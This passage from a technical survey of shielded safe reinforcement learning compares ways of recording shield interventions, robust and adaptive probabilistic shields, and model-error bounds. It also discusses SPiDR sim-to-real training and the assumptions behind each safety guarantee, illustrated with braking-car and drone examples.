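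Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step, shown in the first four rows of the table. The last row shows a newer rule from Goodall and Belardinelli. The penalty is 3. For the last column, we assume that the same situation keeps recurring and that the policy always proposes the action with the higher estimate.

| What the algorithm stores | Hold, after one update | Brake, after one update | What the policy goes on to propose |
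|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 6.75 | 4 | Hold, whose estimate settles at 5.5 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 5.25 | 4 | Brake, after two updates |
| Executed action | 8 | 4.75 | Hold, whose estimate stays at 8 |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposed action | 5.25 | 4.75 | Brake, after two updates |
| Both, with zero value for the proposed action | 4 | 4.75 | Brake, after one update |

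Storing only the executed action accurately records that the car braked. But the shield now blocks holding speed, so the algorithm never corrects its estimate of 8 for that action, and the policy can keep proposing the unsafe action forever. The estimate may have come from an early, untrained shield that let the action through, or from a neural network that generalised from states where holding speed was fine.

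The error can also spread to other states. If a forbidden action in the next state has an estimate of 8, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 instead of 5.5. A Q-learner behind a mask avoids this by taking the maximum over safe actions only.

Storing the proposed action treats the shield as part of the environment. When the policy proposes to hold, the car brakes, so the estimated value of that proposal falls to the value of braking. If the policy sometimes proposes braking too, both estimates settle at 5.5, and the learner has no reason to prefer the safe proposal.

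Which action to store also depends on the algorithm. PPO is on-policy, so it assumes its data came from the current policy, and storing an action the shield chose violates that assumption. DQN, SAC and TD3 are off-policy and can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues stored the executed action and suggested also storing the action the policy proposed, for extra information.

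### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, and ran each combination ten times. Every shield used the same precomputed safe set.

The shielded agents committed no violations. The unshielded ones still committed some after they had finished learning. On the quadrotor, the harder task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. It also intervened less often than projection. (The intervention figures for masking measure the size of the safe set instead, so they are not comparable.)

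Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the unshielded agents. Storing the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, most clearly with PPO, probably because replacement changes the action more and so produces data that the policy is unlikely to have generated. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

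The ranking of the shields is less certain than the advice about penalties. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a balance point, so safety and reward seldom conflict, and continuous masking was at a disadvantage because it needs a centred range. Other studies in the same survey suggest different rankings. In energy management, Ceusters and colleagues got better results with a backup action than with random replacement. In adaptive cruise control, Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

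### Why projection can stop a policy learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a problem they call action aliasing, in which projection turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. If the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, proposals of 0, 1 and 2.4 all become 2.5 and earn the same return, so the policy gets no signal that 2.4 was nearly enough.

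The effect depends on where the designer puts the projection. If it is part of the environment, a neural network called the critic has to learn from experience that all these proposals are equally good. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through it. Writing φ(a) for the projected action, the chain rule gives

dQ/da = (dQ/dφ) × (dφ/da)

When the policy proposes braking at less than 2.5 m/s², φ(a) stays at 2.5, so dφ/da is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the step, even if braking at 4 m/s² would have been better. When an action has several components, the gradient is zero only in the direction the projection moved the action.

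Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs. They assume that the safe set is convex, so each action has only one nearest safe action. The safe set is not convex for a car that must swerve either left or right. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy, but with a suitable correction that design could match or outperform the other.

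The usual correction is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 0 then receives 25 times the penalty of a proposal of 2.4, so the policy can learn which way to move, whereas a constant penalty would be the same for both. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often outperformed constant penalties or no penalty, as well as quadrotor hardware experiments by Bejarano and colleagues with consistent results.

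### Giving rejected actions zero value

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh whatever the unsafe action seems to offer. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid choosing one in RECREG, whose shield and risk budgets appeared earlier. Their safety-aware Bellman operator sets the target for each action as follows:

- If the shield permits the action, the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), as usual.
- If the shield rejects the action, the target is 0.

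After the shield intervenes, the algorithm moves the proposed action's value towards zero and updates the executed action's value as usual. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that applying the operator repeatedly converges to the values of the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

The proof requires rewards that are never negative. This makes zero the lowest possible return, so a rejected action can never have a higher return than a permitted one. The two can still tie, for instance in a task that gives no reward until the agent reaches a goal, and the proof breaks such ties in favour of the permitted action.

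One of RECREG's test tasks does not meet this condition. In Media Streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty and loses 1 point whenever it refills the buffer quickly. Every return is zero or negative, so a rejected "refill slowly" action, with its value of zero, looks at least as good as any other action. The policy may therefore learn to keep proposing it while the shield refills the buffer. Adding 1 to every reward would fix this, and would not change which policy is best, because every episode lasts 40 steps. The designer could also give rejected actions the lowest possible return instead of zero, which is −10 if the smallest reward is −1 and γ is 0.9.

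The operator also depends on correct verdicts from the shield, because a false rejection pushes the value of a good action towards zero. In Mini-Pacman, RECREG with exact probabilities met the 99% safety requirement and earned nearly the full reward of 1. When it had to learn the risks directly, it reached 89.4% safety and a reward of 0.912. When it had to estimate a model first, safety was 98.4% but the reward was only 0.063. (The statistical guarantee for the estimated model belongs to the next section.)

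### Optimal learning in a filtered environment

If the shield stays on, a policy may not need to distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones at all. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a policy can learn the best safe behaviour while treating the shield as part of the environment. They make these main assumptions:

- Rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.
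- Training starts in the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever.
- The filter is perfect: it leaves every safe action unchanged and turns every unsafe action into a safe one.

The agent stays safe throughout training because it starts in the safe set and the filter keeps it there. The filtered environment is also an ordinary Markov decision process, with its own rewards and transition probabilities. An algorithm that converges in such processes therefore converges here too, provided it still explores enough.

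To show that the filter costs no reward in the long run, Oh and colleagues compare the best value available with the filter and the best value available to a policy restricted to safe actions. With φ(s, a) for the action that leaves the filter, these are

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so the best proposal in any state is worth as much as the best safe action. Suppose half braking is worth 6, full braking is worth 5.5, and the filter turns "hold" into full braking. Proposing "hold" or full braking is then worth 5.5, and proposing half braking is worth 6, the same as the best safe action. Since this equality holds in every state, the optimal values with the filter and over safe policies are the same. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment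 is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the agent runs it through the same filter.

The result depends heavily on the filter being perfect. If the filter also rejected half braking, the car could get only 5.5, and training could not recover the difference. In a random environment, a perfect filter has to exclude every possible violation, however unlikely, as an absolute shield does. If random disturbances have no upper limit, such a filter may not exist. The theorem also requires a fixed filter, whereas shields such as Dyna-SAuR's change during training. It doesn't cover how quickly the policy will learn.

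Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a simulated car. In the Goal task the car had to reach a fixed goal without hitting four pillars or a wall. In the Circle task it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained SAC behind two filters, with five runs each:

- A rollout filter worked like model predictive shielding, with a learned backup policy, a horizon of 100 steps and a stopped car as the safe region.
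- A value filter used a neural network's estimate of how safe the car was.

The rollout filter had no violations on either task. The value filter had some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO, a method that limits expected cost. Policies trained behind either filter matched or exceeded the final reward of both baselines. On Circle, the policy behind the rollout filter learned much faster than the others and earned the most reward. Driving fast near a wall exposes an unfiltered learner to crashes, which the filter prevented. On Goal, the direct route was often clear, so there was less unsafe exploration to prevent.

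These results support the theorem, but the filters used a safety policy that had already trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the task policy on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Oh and colleagues also chose the value filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best combination of reward and safety.

### When shields reduce reward

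The camera-based version of RECREG, which learns its model and its shield alongside the policy, lost much more reward. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with an unshielded agent, plain DreamerV3, in the older Safety Gym, with five runs per task.

| Task | Reward: unshielded | Reward: shielded | Violation rate: unshielded | Violation rate: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 22.2 | 17.3 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
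| Point Goal 2 | 20.6 | 7.9 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| Car Goal 1 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.084 | 0.004 |

These tasks were harder than Oh and colleagues' Goal task, because the goal and obstacles moved to random positions each time the robot reached the goal. The shield was also far from a perfect filter, because it had to estimate danger from images with an imperfect model. The training method may have contributed too. In the published algorithm for this version, the task policy trains on simulated rewards alone, without the zero value for rejected actions, so nothing in training discourages it from heading for a hazard until the shield stops it.

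As in the earlier Atari tests, the shield did not reduce reward when the safety rule agreed with the task. In Seaquest, the rule prohibited being hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing without a diver. The same method scored 3,140, compared with 2,440 for the unshielded agent, although scores varied widely between runs.

Some shields also reject more actions than necessary. Recovery RL, an earlier method with separate task and recovery policies, estimates an action's risk assuming the current task policy continues to act behind the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can block an action from which the backup policy could easily recover. RECREG instead estimates the risk assuming the backup policy takes over after the action, so it can permit more actions as that policy improves.

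An agent whose shield keeps it from trying unsafe actions may learn less about how its environment works. Krasowski and colleagues raise this possibility, but their shielded agents learned about as fast as the unshielded ones or faster, and performed better at the start. They attribute the speed partly to the agents having fewer actions to choose from.

### Taking the shield away

Oh and colleagues' guarantee covers the policy and filter together. The policy alone may be unsafe, because the filtered environment gives the same reward for an unsafe proposal as for the safe action that replaces it. In the Q-learning example, "hold" and "brake" can both end up with a Q-value of 5.5. The car brakes after either proposal while the shield is on, but a policy that picks "hold" crashes if the shield is removed.

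The intervention rate roughly measures this dependence, since the shield intervenes when the policy alone would have taken an action the shield classifies as unsafe. In Goodall's Hopper task, the rate was 100%. A high rate can be a problem even with the shield on. Oh and colleagues cite reports of "chattering", in which a policy that doesn't account for its filter repeatedly chooses unsafe actions and the filter repeatedly overrides them, making the agent oscillate.

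Penalising rejected proposals reduces a policy's dependence on the shield. It lowered the intervention rate in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, and it is compatible with Oh and colleagues' theorem. Behind a perfect filter, a policy can earn the highest possible return by proposing only safe actions, without incurring the penalty. Any penalty above zero therefore favours safe proposals among policies that would otherwise earn the same return, without lowering the best achievable reward.

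In practice the size of the penalty still matters, because many algorithms explore by adding noise to their actions. If the car needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² and the policy outputs 2.6 before noise of about 0.3 is added, the proposed braking will often be too weak and incur the penalty. A large penalty trains the policy to brake harder than necessary, while a small one may leave its braking so close to the minimum that it would be unsafe without the shield.

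## What can be guaranteed when the model is wrong

Suppose the shield's model uses a braking rate of 5 m/s², but on a wet road the example car manages only 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 11 metres from an obstacle. In simulation it stops with a metre to spare, so the shield accepts this state. The real car needs 12.5 metres and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. The proof that the shield keeps the car safe is still valid, but only for a car that brakes at the modelled rate of 5 m/s².

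An engineer can restore safety by giving the shield a range of braking rates and making it plan for the worst one. Control engineers call this assuming a bounded disturbance. For each of three assumptions, the table shows the distance at which the car starts braking (second column) and the result on the wet road (last column).

| Lowest braking rate in the range | Distance required at 10 m/s | Highest speed allowed at 11 m | Result on the wet road |
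|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry) | 10 m | 10.5 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (wet) | 12.5 m | 9.4 m/s | Stops just in time |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 50 m | 4.7 m/s | Stops 37.5 m short |

The safety guarantee covers only the range of conditions the engineer chose to plan for. A car that plans for wet roads loses little performance on dry ones, but it isn't protected on ice. If the engineer includes ice, the car is safe on all three surfaces but has to pass obstacles very slowly, even on dry roads. When several quantities are uncertain, such as friction, mass and motor strength, the worst combination can also be hard to find, and it may change as the car moves.

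### From one-step errors to the risk of a violation

Many models predict probabilities, so their errors need a different measure, usually the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a gust of wind and the true chance is 12%, the distance is 0.02.

Suppose this distance is at most α in every state. Then it is possible to run the model and the real environment side by side, with linked random draws, so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. They stay together for n steps with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. As long as they are together, either both violate the constraint or neither does. The real and simulated probabilities of a violation within n steps therefore differ by at most

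1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ nα

With α = 0.001 and a horizon of n = 30 steps, the difference is at most 3 percentage points, so an action with a simulated risk of 2% has a real risk of at most 5%. The bound is close to the best possible, because if the model predicts no danger and the real agent crashes with probability α at every step, the difference is exactly 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

A shield that samples rollouts also has to allow for bad luck in the sample. For approximate model-based shielding, described earlier, Goodall and Belardinelli give two conditions under which the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. The per-step error α must be at most ε/n, and the number of rollouts m must satisfy

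m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

For ε = δ = 0.05 and n = 30, this requires 2,952 rollouts and a per-step error below 0.0017.

The limit on the per-step error α is twice as large as it should be. The rollouts use up half of ε, which leaves 0.025 for the model's error. The proof bounds that error by nα/2 because it compares how often each state occurs, averaged over the rollout. But a crash at any step makes the whole trajectory unsafe, and the bound for whole trajectories is nα. In the example of the model that predicts no danger, a per-step error of 0.0017 produces a crash probability of about 4.9%, roughly twice the 2.5% left for the model's error. The per-step error therefore has to be below ε/(2n), or about 0.00083. The version for continuous states that Goodall and Belardinelli published in 2024 measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and its condition does imply this stricter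 limit.

The 5% chance of a bad estimate applies to each check, and a 1,000-step episode has 1,000 checks. To be 95% sure that all of them are accurate, the shield must lower the chance per check to δ = 0.00005. This takes 8,478 rollouts per check instead of 2,952, which is less than three times as many for a chance 1,000 times smaller. More rollouts do not reduce the model's own error.

In the Atari experiments, the shield used 512 rollouts with ε = 0.09, which would give over 99.9% confidence in each estimate if the model were exact. If the model's error takes up half of ε, the formula guarantees only about 75% confidence, and the per-step error still has to be below 0.0015. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that DreamerV3's training reduces the divergence between predicted and observed latent states, and prove that this divergence limits the error in the underlying states. But training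 reduces the average divergence over recorded data, and the theorem requires a limit in every state, or at least every state that matters for safety.

Total variation is also a poor measure of some kinds of error. If the model predicts that the car will be at exactly 11.5 metres and the car ends up at 11.501, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless. Randomness in the car's motion helps only a little. If the car's position after one step has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the 2024 condition requires the model's average prediction to be within 0.17 millimetres of the truth. The slightly wrong braking model from earlier was off by 1 millimetre after its first step, which exceeds this limit.

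### How much data the bounds demand

When there are few enough states to list, the model can be a table of how often each action led to each next state. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a state's per-step error is at most α, with confidence 1 − δ, if the agent has tried every relevant action there at least

(|S|²/α²) ln(2|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.00083, this is about 139 billion times. An agent that acts ten times a second would need 440 years to try one action in one state often enough.

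Much of this figure comes from the proof technique, which estimates the probability of each next state separately and adds up the largest possible errors, as if all 100 next states were equally plausible. Goodall and Belardinelli note that in a grid world with only four possible next states, 4 can replace |S|. That reduces the requirement to about 149 million tries, or 172 days.

RECREG, whose shield and training method appeared earlier, has a similar theorem for the version that estimates its model from data. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's long-run risk reaches the step's limit ε_t, its risk within some finite horizon H* does too. SMBPO's penalty relies on a similar assumption. The required number of visits to every state-action pair is then proportional to

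(H*/ε′)² |S| ln(|A||S|/δ)

Here ε′ is the error that the shield can tolerate, which must be smaller than ε_t. The count grows with |S| instead of its square, which makes it 100 times smaller for 100 states. However, ε_t is only one step's share of the total risk, and that share was 0.0005 in the earlier example of an equal split. With ε′ close to 0.0005 and H* = 30, the expression comes to about 3 trillion visits, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

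These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In small test environments, RECREG reached the required safety in almost all cases with far less experience than they require, and the exceptions were mostly in the larger environments. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires data on every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones. A working shield prevents the agent from collecting that data, so it has to come from somewhere else.

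### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) avoids these enormous counts by measuring how uncertain each probability is, given the available data, and building that uncertainty into the shield. The shield is strict when there is little data and relaxes as more arrives.

For each transition, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability based on how often an event occurred in a number of trials. It then assumes that an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The lowest risk the agent can guarantee from state s is

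x(s) = min over a of { max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′|s, a) · x(s′) }

with x = 1 in every unsafe state. This is the earlier recursion for a known model with an added maximum.

The drone on the small grid shows the effect. From cell 3B, the drone crashes if it flies north and there is a gust. From 2A, a crash takes two gusts in a row. Suppose the designer has seen gusts on 10% of test flights and treats each interval separately at 95% confidence.

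| Gusts in test flights | Interval for a gust | Worst-case risk from 3B | Worst-case risk from 2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.2% to 31.7% | 31.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 12.0% | 1.4% |

A shield that used the point estimate of 10% would calculate the risk from 2A as 1% in all three rows. With a limit of 5%, it would let the drone enter 2A after 20 test flights, when the true risk could still be twice the limit.

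The shield controls total risk with the budget method described earlier, in which the agent divides its budget among the possible next states. The average of those states' budgets, weighted by probability, must now stay within the agent's current budget even under the worst-case probabilities. In the earlier example, the budget was 0.5 and the action led to state X with probability 10% and otherwise to Y. Giving X a budget of 1 leaves 0.44 for Y. If the probability of X could be as high as 17.6%, only 0.39 is left. The minimum budget for each state is now its worst-case risk x(s).

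#### Why it is safe, and what it costs

In the safety proof, the budget is an upper limit on the remaining risk. An unsafe state requires a budget of 1. The expected budget never rises from one step to the next, whichever probabilities in the intervals are the true ones, so the probability of ending up in an unsafe state can't exceed the initial budget. This holds for every policy that follows the shield, including one that is still being trained.

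The guarantee depends on every interval containing its true probability. If there are ψ transitions and each interval fails with probability τ, all the intervals hold with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For 95% confidence over 1,000 transitions, τ has to be 0.00005, which makes each interval considerably wider than the ones in the table.

The paper also proves that the shield is no stricter than the uncertainty requires. If the risks x(s) are exact, the shielded agent can do as well as any policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals. Earlier work on interval models used permissive policies, which were safe but blocked more than necessary.

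How much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy in the true environment depends on three things: how precisely the program calculates the worst-case risks, how far the intervals reach from the true probabilities, and how much room the safety limit leaves. With discounting, the loss is at most a fraction of the full range of possible returns. If the risk calculations introduce no error of their own, that fraction is the smallest value, over all T, of

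γ^T + (Tη + D)/(κ + Tη + D)

Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any that the intervals allow. D is the largest gap, in any state, between the lowest achievable risk under the worst probabilities in the intervals and the lowest achievable risk under the true ones. κ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the limit in the worst case. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.02 and η = 0.001, the bound would allow a loss of 79% of the range even if D were zero. With η = 0.00001, it would allow about 5%. More data shrinks both η and D, so the theorem shows that the loss eventually disappears, but it gives little information about the loss from a shield built with a realistic amount of data. When the shield uses a simplified set of states, the theorem also needs stronger assumptions than the safety proof does.

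#### The need to know what is possible

Counting outcomes can't prove that an event never happens. An event that has not occurred in 100 trials can still have a probability as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the worst-case calculation has to allow a 3.6% chance of a crash after every action, even over open ground. Over 30 steps, the chance of a crash reaches 67%, so no shield can meet a sensible limit.

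One solution is to supply the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action without their probabilities. For instance, an engineer may know that a gust can push the drone only one cell east. The other solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other next state is possible.

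Suppose an action has led to the same state every time and τ is 0.00005. The designer needs 207 trials to rule out any other outcome if p_min is 5%, and about 10,600 if it is 0.1%. The designer can't confirm p_min from the data, and an accident less likely than p_min could go unnoticed.

#### Experiments

The tests compared four shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. One shield used the true probabilities and another used point estimates. The other two were robust shields, one with a known transition graph and one with a known minimum probability. A simulator supplied at most 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%.

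Both robust shields met the required safety level whenever the program could build them. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently fell short on safety with a small or moderate number of samples. With very little data, the robust method sometimes couldn't produce a shield. In the slippery version of Pacman, for example, the intervals were so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case. As the number of samples increased, the rewards approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

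The safety measurements are too coarse to test the guarantee closely. Each measurement used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. The point-estimate shield's failures are more informative because they were large enough to show up in such a small test.

The simulator in these tests was also the environment the agent learned in. If the samples come from a simulator and the agent then acts in the real world, the intervals cover only the error from limited sampling. A million samples from a simulator with the wrong friction will give very narrow intervals around the wrong probabilities.

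### Learning the intervals while exploring

In their August 2026 paper, Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has to collect its data in the environment where violations matter. It can't choose its starting state, and it has the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. Their method, adaptive probabilistic shielding, estimates these probabilities as the agent learns and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

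By default, the shield permits an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits actions whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest. This fallback is often needed at first, because without data almost every action looks dangerous.

Brorholt and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals with a statistical guarantee, but they are wide. With a failure probability of 0.0001 per interval, 1,000 trials give an interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points. If an event never occurred in those trials, the upper limit on its probability would be 7%, compared with 1% using the Clopper–Pearson method. The default method starts from a prior interval and narrows it faster, but without a guarantee.

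#### Robust or optimistic

A shield can use either end of a risk interval. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it until more data raises the lower end above 20%.

The robust shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried as well as actions known to be risky, so the agent never collects the data that would show a rarely tried action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent explore on 5% of steps by picking a random action from the full set, including actions the shield forbids. Without this exception, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield allowed one route, and missed better routes in two of the five test environments. However, no guarantee holds during training with this exception, because a single random action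 can cause a violation.

A robust shield did not always produce the safer policy. In a task where one aircraft must avoid another, the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often. The intervals along that route became narrow, so its worst-case risk looked lower than that of less familiar routes. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route even though a safer one might have existed, while the optimistic shield let the agent look for a safer one.

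#### Results

The researchers ran each setting 100 times. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with and without the adaptive shield differed most in two tasks. In one, the agent chose between a safe road and a more profitable one with a risk at every step. The unshielded agent learned a policy that violated the rule in 40% of episodes. With the default adaptive shield, the agent learned a policy that never violated the rule but earned about half as much reward.

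In the other task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that could drag it in. Without a shield, it failed in 99% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it failed in 4.5% and earned a reward of 19.9. With the adaptive shield, it failed in about 4% but earned only 8.3, because the shield had to treat uncertainty as danger. The table shows how the horizon affected the adaptive shield on this task.

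| Horizon | Reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 steps | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |

On the two-road task, every horizon up to 75 steps left the agent on the dangerous road, which takes 100 steps to travel.

Recomputing the shield more often did not reliably help. In a task where an ant must get round a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −10.7 and violations in 9.7% of episodes, compared with 6.1 and 4.0% when updating every 2,000. On the gravity task, frequent updates eliminated violations but left the agent with a negative reward. Each new shield changes the environment the agent has to learn, and a shield based on little data may restrict the agent to a poor route.

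The 5% limit, like other limits on single decisions, doesn't cap the final policy's total risk, which can exceed 5% even when the estimates are good. In the aircraft task, the default shield's policy broke the rule in 8.3% of episodes. The shield mostly relied on its fallback rule in this task because the other aircraft's random movements take a lot of data to learn.

### From the simulator to a robot

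A robot's states are continuous, and its designers may have no real data before the first test. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a policy can satisfy the constraint in training and still be unsafe, because the training algorithm averages the cost over all the versions. If a policy never crashes in nine simulated road conditions and crashes on 10% of trips in the tenth, its average crash rate is 1%, but on a real road like the tenth it would crash on 10% of trips.

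SPiDR replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's outcomes have to move to match another's. If the model puts the car at 11.5 metres and it ends up at 11.501, the distance is 1 millimetre instead of the maximum possible. As and colleagues prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average distance

The average distance is the one-step gap between simulator and reality, averaged along the policy's simulated trajectories. L measures how quickly the expected future cost changes with the state. If γ is 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the average gap is 1 millimetre, the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most 0.1. With a cost limit of 0.2, the policy is then safe if its simulated cost is at most 0.1.

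The bound requires a finite L, which excludes some natural definitions of cost. If every collision has a cost of 1 and the dynamics are deterministic, moving the car back by a millimetre can change its future cost from 1 to 0, so L is infinite. A cost based on impact energy avoids this, because the energy is proportional to the extra distance the car would have needed to stop. Random noise in the car's motion can also smooth out the jump.

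#### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR can't measure the gap between simulation and reality from inside a simulator, so it estimates the gap from differences between simulators' predictions. At each training step, it runs the same action in several simulators with different physical parameters and computes the variance of their predictions. It adds this variance, multiplied by a constant λ, to the cost. An ordinary algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then train the policy.

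Suppose three simulators have braking rates of 4, 5 and 6 m/s². After a tenth of a second of full braking, they predict that the car has slowed by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 m/s, a variance of 0.01. If the car holds its speed, their predictions match and the penalty is zero. Braking at half strength for twice as long halves the total penalty, so the penalty favors braking early and gently. But a large λ could discourage an emergency stop.

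As and colleagues prove that a policy that satisfies the limit on the penalised cost also satisfies the original limit in the real world. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the penalty is at least as large as the true effect of the gap between simulation and reality. They show that the variance gives a large enough penalty with a suitable λ if the gap is bounded, but the right λ depends on the real system, so the designer has to choose it by experiment. If the real road is icy but all the simulators brake at 4 to 6 m/s², they disagree only as much as before, and the penalty is far too small. The theorem also limits only the expected cost, so it can permit a rare but serious violation.

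#### Hardware evidence

As and colleagues trained policies with SPiDR only in simulation, then tested them on two real robots. The policies satisfied their safety constraints and performed at least as well as those trained with standard domain randomisation, which did not always satisfy the constraints. In a recorded trajectory of a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. That supports using disagreement as a warning, but two robots are too few to estimate how often the warning will fail to appear.

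Other methods use real data or a better simulator. In work described by As and colleagues, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) trained a collection of policies in simulation and used data from the real system to choose a safe one. Hsu and colleagues (2023) added fine-tuning in a more accurate simulator before deployment. Both groups tested their methods on real robots. SPiDR needs neither real data nor an expensive intermediate simulator, but without them it cannot detect that its range of simulators is wrong.

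#### Adversarial simulation and tests on new worlds

A designer can also train a policy against the worst simulator instead of the average one. Bossens (2024) trains an opponent that looks for harmful changes in the dynamics. This training is hard because the worst case for safety can differ from the worst case for reward. The opponent can show that a policy is unsafe by finding a crash, but it may be too weak to find the worst case, so finding no crash doesn't guarantee safety.

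Testing a finished policy in new simulated worlds gives a simple statistical guarantee. If the policy completes a trial in each of 300 randomly generated worlds without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that it would fail in at most 1% of further trials in worlds generated the same way. This doesn't require knowing how the policy works. But the guarantee applies to the real world only if the real world resembles a typical generated one, and the designer must not reuse the 300 worlds as a test after using them to improve the policy.

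### What each guarantee assumes

The table lists the guarantees roughly by how easy their assumptions are to check, starting with the easiest. Adaptive shielding is not included because its exploration bypasses the shield.

| Method | What it limits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shield, known graph | Total probability of a violation, at a stated confidence | The samples come from the real environment, and the graph omits no possible transition |
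| Robust shield, unknown graph | The same | The samples come from the real environment, and every possible transition has at least the assumed probability |
| Worst case over a physical range | All violations | The true values stay within the range |
| Tests in random simulated worlds | Probability of a violation in a new world | Reality resembles the generated worlds |
| SPiDR | Expected cost | The penalty is at least as large as the effect of the unknown gap |
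| Error bound for a learned model | Error in the estimated risk of a violation | The one-step error is tiny in every state that matters |

The robust shields rank highest because designers can check most of their assumptions by counting, but they only work when the number of states is manageable. The methods that work for complicated robots depend on assumptions about the real world that no simulation can confirm. A car maker can measure braking on wet roads and ice, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a neural network's largest error over all the images a camera might produce.

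**Unmodelled variables** can defeat any of these methods. Suppose the drone's designer collects 1,000 test flights without recording the weather. Gusts occur on 5% of moves on the 90% of days that are calm, and on 55% of moves on stormy days. The overall rate is 10%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval puts it between 8.2% and 12.0%. From cell 2A, the robust calculation therefore gives a risk of at most 1.4%. But gusts cluster on stormy days, when the chance of two in a row is 30%. Averaged over all days, that chance is 3.3%, more than twice the supposed maximum. More test flights would narrow the interval around 10% without correcting this error. To correct it, the designer has to add the weather to the state.

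None of the methods account for mislabelled states. Each one limits the probability of reaching states labelled unsafe, or the cost of doing so. If the drone's map leaves out a power line, the method treats flying into the line as safe, however accurate its model of the wind is.

**A changing environment** makes old data misleading. Suppose the designer has recorded gusts on 10% of 10,000 flights, and then the season changes and the rate doubles to 20%. After another 1,000 flights, the combined data gives an estimate of 10.9%, with an interval of roughly 10.3% to 11.5%, far below the true rate. If the designer discards the old flights, the interval is about 18% to 23%, which is wider but contains the true rate. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment doesn't change. Without that assumption, a designer needs a way to detect the change and a shield that can work with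 little data again.

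## Measuring the cost and testing the protection

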